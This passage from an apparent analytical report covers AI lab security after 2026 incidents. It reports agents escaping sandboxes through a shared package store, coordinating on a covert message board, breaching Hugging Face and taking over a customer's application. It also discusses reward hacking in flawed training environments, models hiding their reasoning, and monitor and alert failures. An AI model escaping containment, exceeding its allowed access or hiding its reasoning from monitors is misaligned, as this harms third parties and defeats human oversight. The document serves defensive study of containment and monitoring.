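Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff's access will not be comparable to an employee's. They have six weeks from early December, take no payment, and must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

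Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction is serious because an internal-only model carried out most of the July attack. If Transluce found the same warning signs in a similar model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months on models in training, in tests and in internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act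 against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

These assessors could see problems much earlier than someone testing a finished model, especially METR, which will be able to sample checkpoints from a large training run. But OpenAI has asked them mainly how its models behave and whether anyone would notice misbehaviour. None of the four assignments is to test whether a model could break through the company's research network, so OpenAI still depends mostly on its own tests for that.

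## What stronger security costs and whether it keeps up

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI rebuilt much of the security around their hacking tests and training runs. The work took engineers away from other projects and held up training for weeks at a time. It has probably made a repeat of the July compromise less likely. But each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, and people at the companies disagree about whether security can keep up with the models.

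### Isolation and network limits

Before July, OpenAI relied largely on keeping its hacking tests off the internet to make them safe. In its plan of action, OpenAI instead assumes that a model will sometimes take over a workload, a service or a machine, possibly through a flaw nobody knew about. The company wants such a model to have few or no ways out, even if it controls a whole research cluster.

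High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service. When they need web material, they can use a service that holds saved copies. Other research workloads can access live pages only with case-by-case approval. Separate controls around the sandbox and the cluster enforce these limits, so if one fails, the other should still hold.

OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads can still reach. This is probably the most valuable change, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package store in May and again in July, after a rebuild. Removing a service also removes its undiscovered flaws, which patching leaves in place.

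Anthropic had started similar work in early April, before the July disclosures. Its security team had decided that the company's "exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and employees were running autonomous agents on a scale the existing access controls weren't built for. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data.

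Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, where Claude broke into real companies. Spending on a company's own network does little to secure a test that runs on someone else's. Anthropic has since set conditions for outside testers and moved its riskiest in-house hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. Restricting internet access may make the tests less realistic, because a model without it could score lower than it would in a real attack.

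### Monitoring

OpenAI used to monitor models' written reasoning mainly in its employees' coding agents. It now wants to do so in every workload where a model can use tools, including hacking tests and reinforcement learning.

The company says its August monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In its timeline, agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10. Staff now have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause would have come by 05:08, about four and a half hours before an agent found the 14 Hugging Face logins. The pause would very likely have prevented the breach, but it might still have come too late for Modal's customer, whose application the agents took over on July 9.

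This assumes someone would have acted on the alert. On June 27, on-call staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

OpenAI is also adding decoys that set off an alarm when a model touches them, more sensors on individual machines, and automated checks that its controls still work. These measures don't require a model to write down its plans, which is important because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

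Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Such an accident could undo much of the other work, since monitoring can't detect problems in a run that isn't connected to it.

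### Shutdown and escalation

In July, some OpenAI employees knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of the response didn't. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run or cut off a system. The triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The notes agents left in the package store in May would have qualified, even though writing them didn't require breaking into anything.

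Some of the shutdown tools that OpenAI listed under "Changes made" were unfinished when it published its plan on August 26. The company was still developing a way to halt all tests of a given type at once, and a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it paged didn't respond. Both would have been useful on July 19, because responders didn't fully block new tests until the next day.

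Government advice has moved in the same direction. The Australian government's guide *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, 2026, tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to give agents short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Much of this is ordinary security practice, but before the agents' actions exposed the problem, a rehearsal could have revealed how slowly OpenAI's alerts led to a shutdown.

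A rule that pauses work whenever staff are unsure also makes false alarms more disruptive. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the July disclosures. Over that many runs, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would page staff about 14 times, which a team could handle. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, it would page them about 1,400 times, and staff might start dismissing alarms out of habit.

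Better detection helps much less if the people who read the alerts don't believe them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

### What the work cost

During its spring effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

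Anthropic doesn't say how much this work cost. If the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year each and spent three months on it, the work would have cost about $19 million, roughly a quarter of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Some of the engineers worked on reliability, so not all of that would be security spending. The company may have lost more money by not building other features during that time.

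In April, Anthropic also stopped for about a month making changes to its production training environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise. It had been producing new ones faster than its systems could check them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

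The freeze was mainly about the quality of training, but it also matters for security. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments produced a model that attacked simulated company systems. Shortly before the freeze, the company had found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking and so weaken a monitor that the security team relies on.

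OpenAI's best-known pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. Greenberg's *OpenAI Pauses AI Training Following Security Breaches* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while other training continued. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run, but it still released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after discovering its part in the Hugging Face breach.

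| Organisation | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to production training environments | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
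| AISI | Its highest-risk hacking tests | About two months before most testing resumed |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

Adding up these periods would overstate the disruption, because several overlapped and other work carried on. The July incident also led directly to an investigation, rebuilding work and damage to Hugging Face, which spending on prevention might have avoided.

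The restrictions will also hinder research for as long as they last. OpenAI had given some agents web access because their tasks needed it, and its researchers must now work with saved pages or ask for permission. Some experiments will take longer, and others may not happen. OpenAI's plan includes no estimate of how much research will be delayed or lost, which makes it hard to judge whether staff will keep accepting the restrictions as memories of July fade.

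### The advantages of the defender

A developer has its strongest model before outsiders do, so it can use the model to search its own network for flaws first. AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An outsider who relies on downloadable models, which can run without the company's filters, is therefore some months behind. This lead has shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

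A developer's lead also protects it less against attackers who use another company's frontier model. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI with the help of Claude, a rival's product. OpenAI could have searched its systems with its own best model and still missed a flaw that Claude could help people find.

Owning the network is a more durable advantage. A developer can read its own source code and configurations, and can fix a flaw or shut down the service that contains it. An outside attacker has to discover how the network is set up and usually can't test an attack without risking detection. The advantage is smaller against an undirected attack by one of the developer's own agents, which already has some of this knowledge and access.

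Searching for weaknesses with a model is also cheap, as AISI's exercise on its own research platform showed. Anthropic has used its models to search its sandboxes for weaknesses since developing Mythos Preview, and it now has unreleased models try to break out of the virtual machines it uses for isolation. OpenAI is building tools to test its research environments regularly in the same way, and aims to eventually run these tests continuously.

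Developers have another reason for optimism when the likely attacker is their own model. If they use the same model to search for flaws, it may also miss in an attack the flaws it missed in the search. This works only if the search gets about as much computing power as the attack. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents pooled what they had learned. A search by a few agents over a weekend would be weak evidence of what a group of that size could find.

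There is still little public evidence that such searches make developers safer. The lack of sandbox escapes in Anthropic's recent internal tests is hard to interpret because the company hasn't said how often its models tried to escape. Neither company has published how many serious flaws its models found in its own research network, or how long it took to fix them.

### Missed flaws and slow repairs

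An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed. Suppose a sandbox has ten flaws that a model could exploit, and the defender's search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 65%.

Layers of security help a great deal if they are independent. If the model has a 65% chance of having a way through each of three layers, the chance that it has a way through all of them is 0.65³, or about 28%. The table shows this chance for different numbers of flaws and qualities of search, assuming that the developer repairs every flaw it finds and the model finds all the rest.

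| Exploitable flaws in each of three layers | Search finds each flaw with 90% chance | Search finds each flaw with 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 68% | 0.6% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a new model can make an unchanged network less safe if it is better at hacking and can exploit flaws its predecessor couldn't. If the number of flaws it can exploit in each layer doubles from 10 to 20, and the developer still finds only 90% of them, the chance of a way out rises from 28% to 68%. A search that finds 99% keeps the chance below 1% in both cases. A developer can therefore offset much of the increase by searching again, thoroughly, with each new model.

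Security layers are rarely independent in practice, as OpenAI's shared login and package store showed in July. Three barriers that share a password may offer little more protection than one. OpenAI now describes its network limits as overlapping controls that operate separately. That is the right response, but only further attacks will show how separate the controls are.

Fixing flaws is also harder to speed up than finding them. After OpenAI rebuilt the package store in July, its agents' first three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but they soon found another route. OpenAI could block the known flaws itself, but only JFrog could permanently fix the software. A developer that depends on other companies' products can use its best model to search them for flaws, but may still have to wait for someone else to fix them.

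The shortage of people could get worse as searches improve. As AISI's engineers found, someone has to separate the serious flaws from the false reports. If a search that costs a few hundred pounds produces weeks of checking and repair, doubling the computing budget for searches without adding engineers will mostly produce a longer list of unchecked reports. Extra money is probably better spent on staff who can check and fix what the models find.

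The network keeps changing. Anthropic cited how quickly it was adding infrastructure as one reason for its spring effort, and concluded that security had to grow along with it. A network that passed a thorough search in April may contain services in June that no one has examined. Most of the 150 reassigned engineers went back to their products once their teams had met the criteria, so the reassignment could only be a partial solution.

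Scores on OpenAI's Sandbox Bench jumped from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Defences that OpenAI had judged by Sol's results would therefore have needed reassessing as soon as Astra was running.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a detailed argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power. Requiring the documentation before training continues is an improvement on a framework that acts mainly when a model reaches a threshold. But a developer that writes and approves its own safety case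 could still persuade itself that weak containment is good enough.

Reducing what a model can reach seems a safer long-term defence than relying on finding every flaw. The next model may find flaws in a patched service that earlier models couldn't, but it can't exploit a connection that the developer has removed. Developers still have to keep some connections, because a model that can't receive tasks or return results is useless to them.

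### The dispute over pace

By October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had concluded that AI progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", especially because risks now arise while developers are still building a model. AISI hopes to work with companies on better methods that could later become formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

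Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

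These employees know things that outsiders don't, so their doubts deserve weight. But the report leaves unclear what "hard to contain" means in practice. Escaping a well-built sandbox would be much stronger evidence that a model's hacking ability has overtaken security than repeatedly getting out of misconfigured ones. The most worried employees may also have been the most willing to talk to a reporter.

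Neither company claimed in its reply that its containment is sufficient. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That last point is relevant because, according to Axios, staff have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would protect the public from customers who misuse a model, but it wouldn't protect the company's research network, where the model would still be running, perhaps with broader access than any customer could give it.

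Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. He said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research is continuing.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay if it lasts exactly six weeks. Part of the difference is probably because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what it learns to make up some of the lost time.

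That estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay will slow the field much, but it doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic's own network will become. The delay gives the company's engineers a full six weeks more to prepare before the next model exists. On AISI's February estimate, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete grows by about 23% in that time. A security team that used the six weeks well could plausibly make up for that growth, particularly by removing shared services and old accounts.

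Delaying the next training run does less to address the risk from models Anthropic already has. They remain in use while the engineers work, and if Axios's sources are right, some are already hard to contain. For those models, tighter limits on what they can access matter more than the delay.
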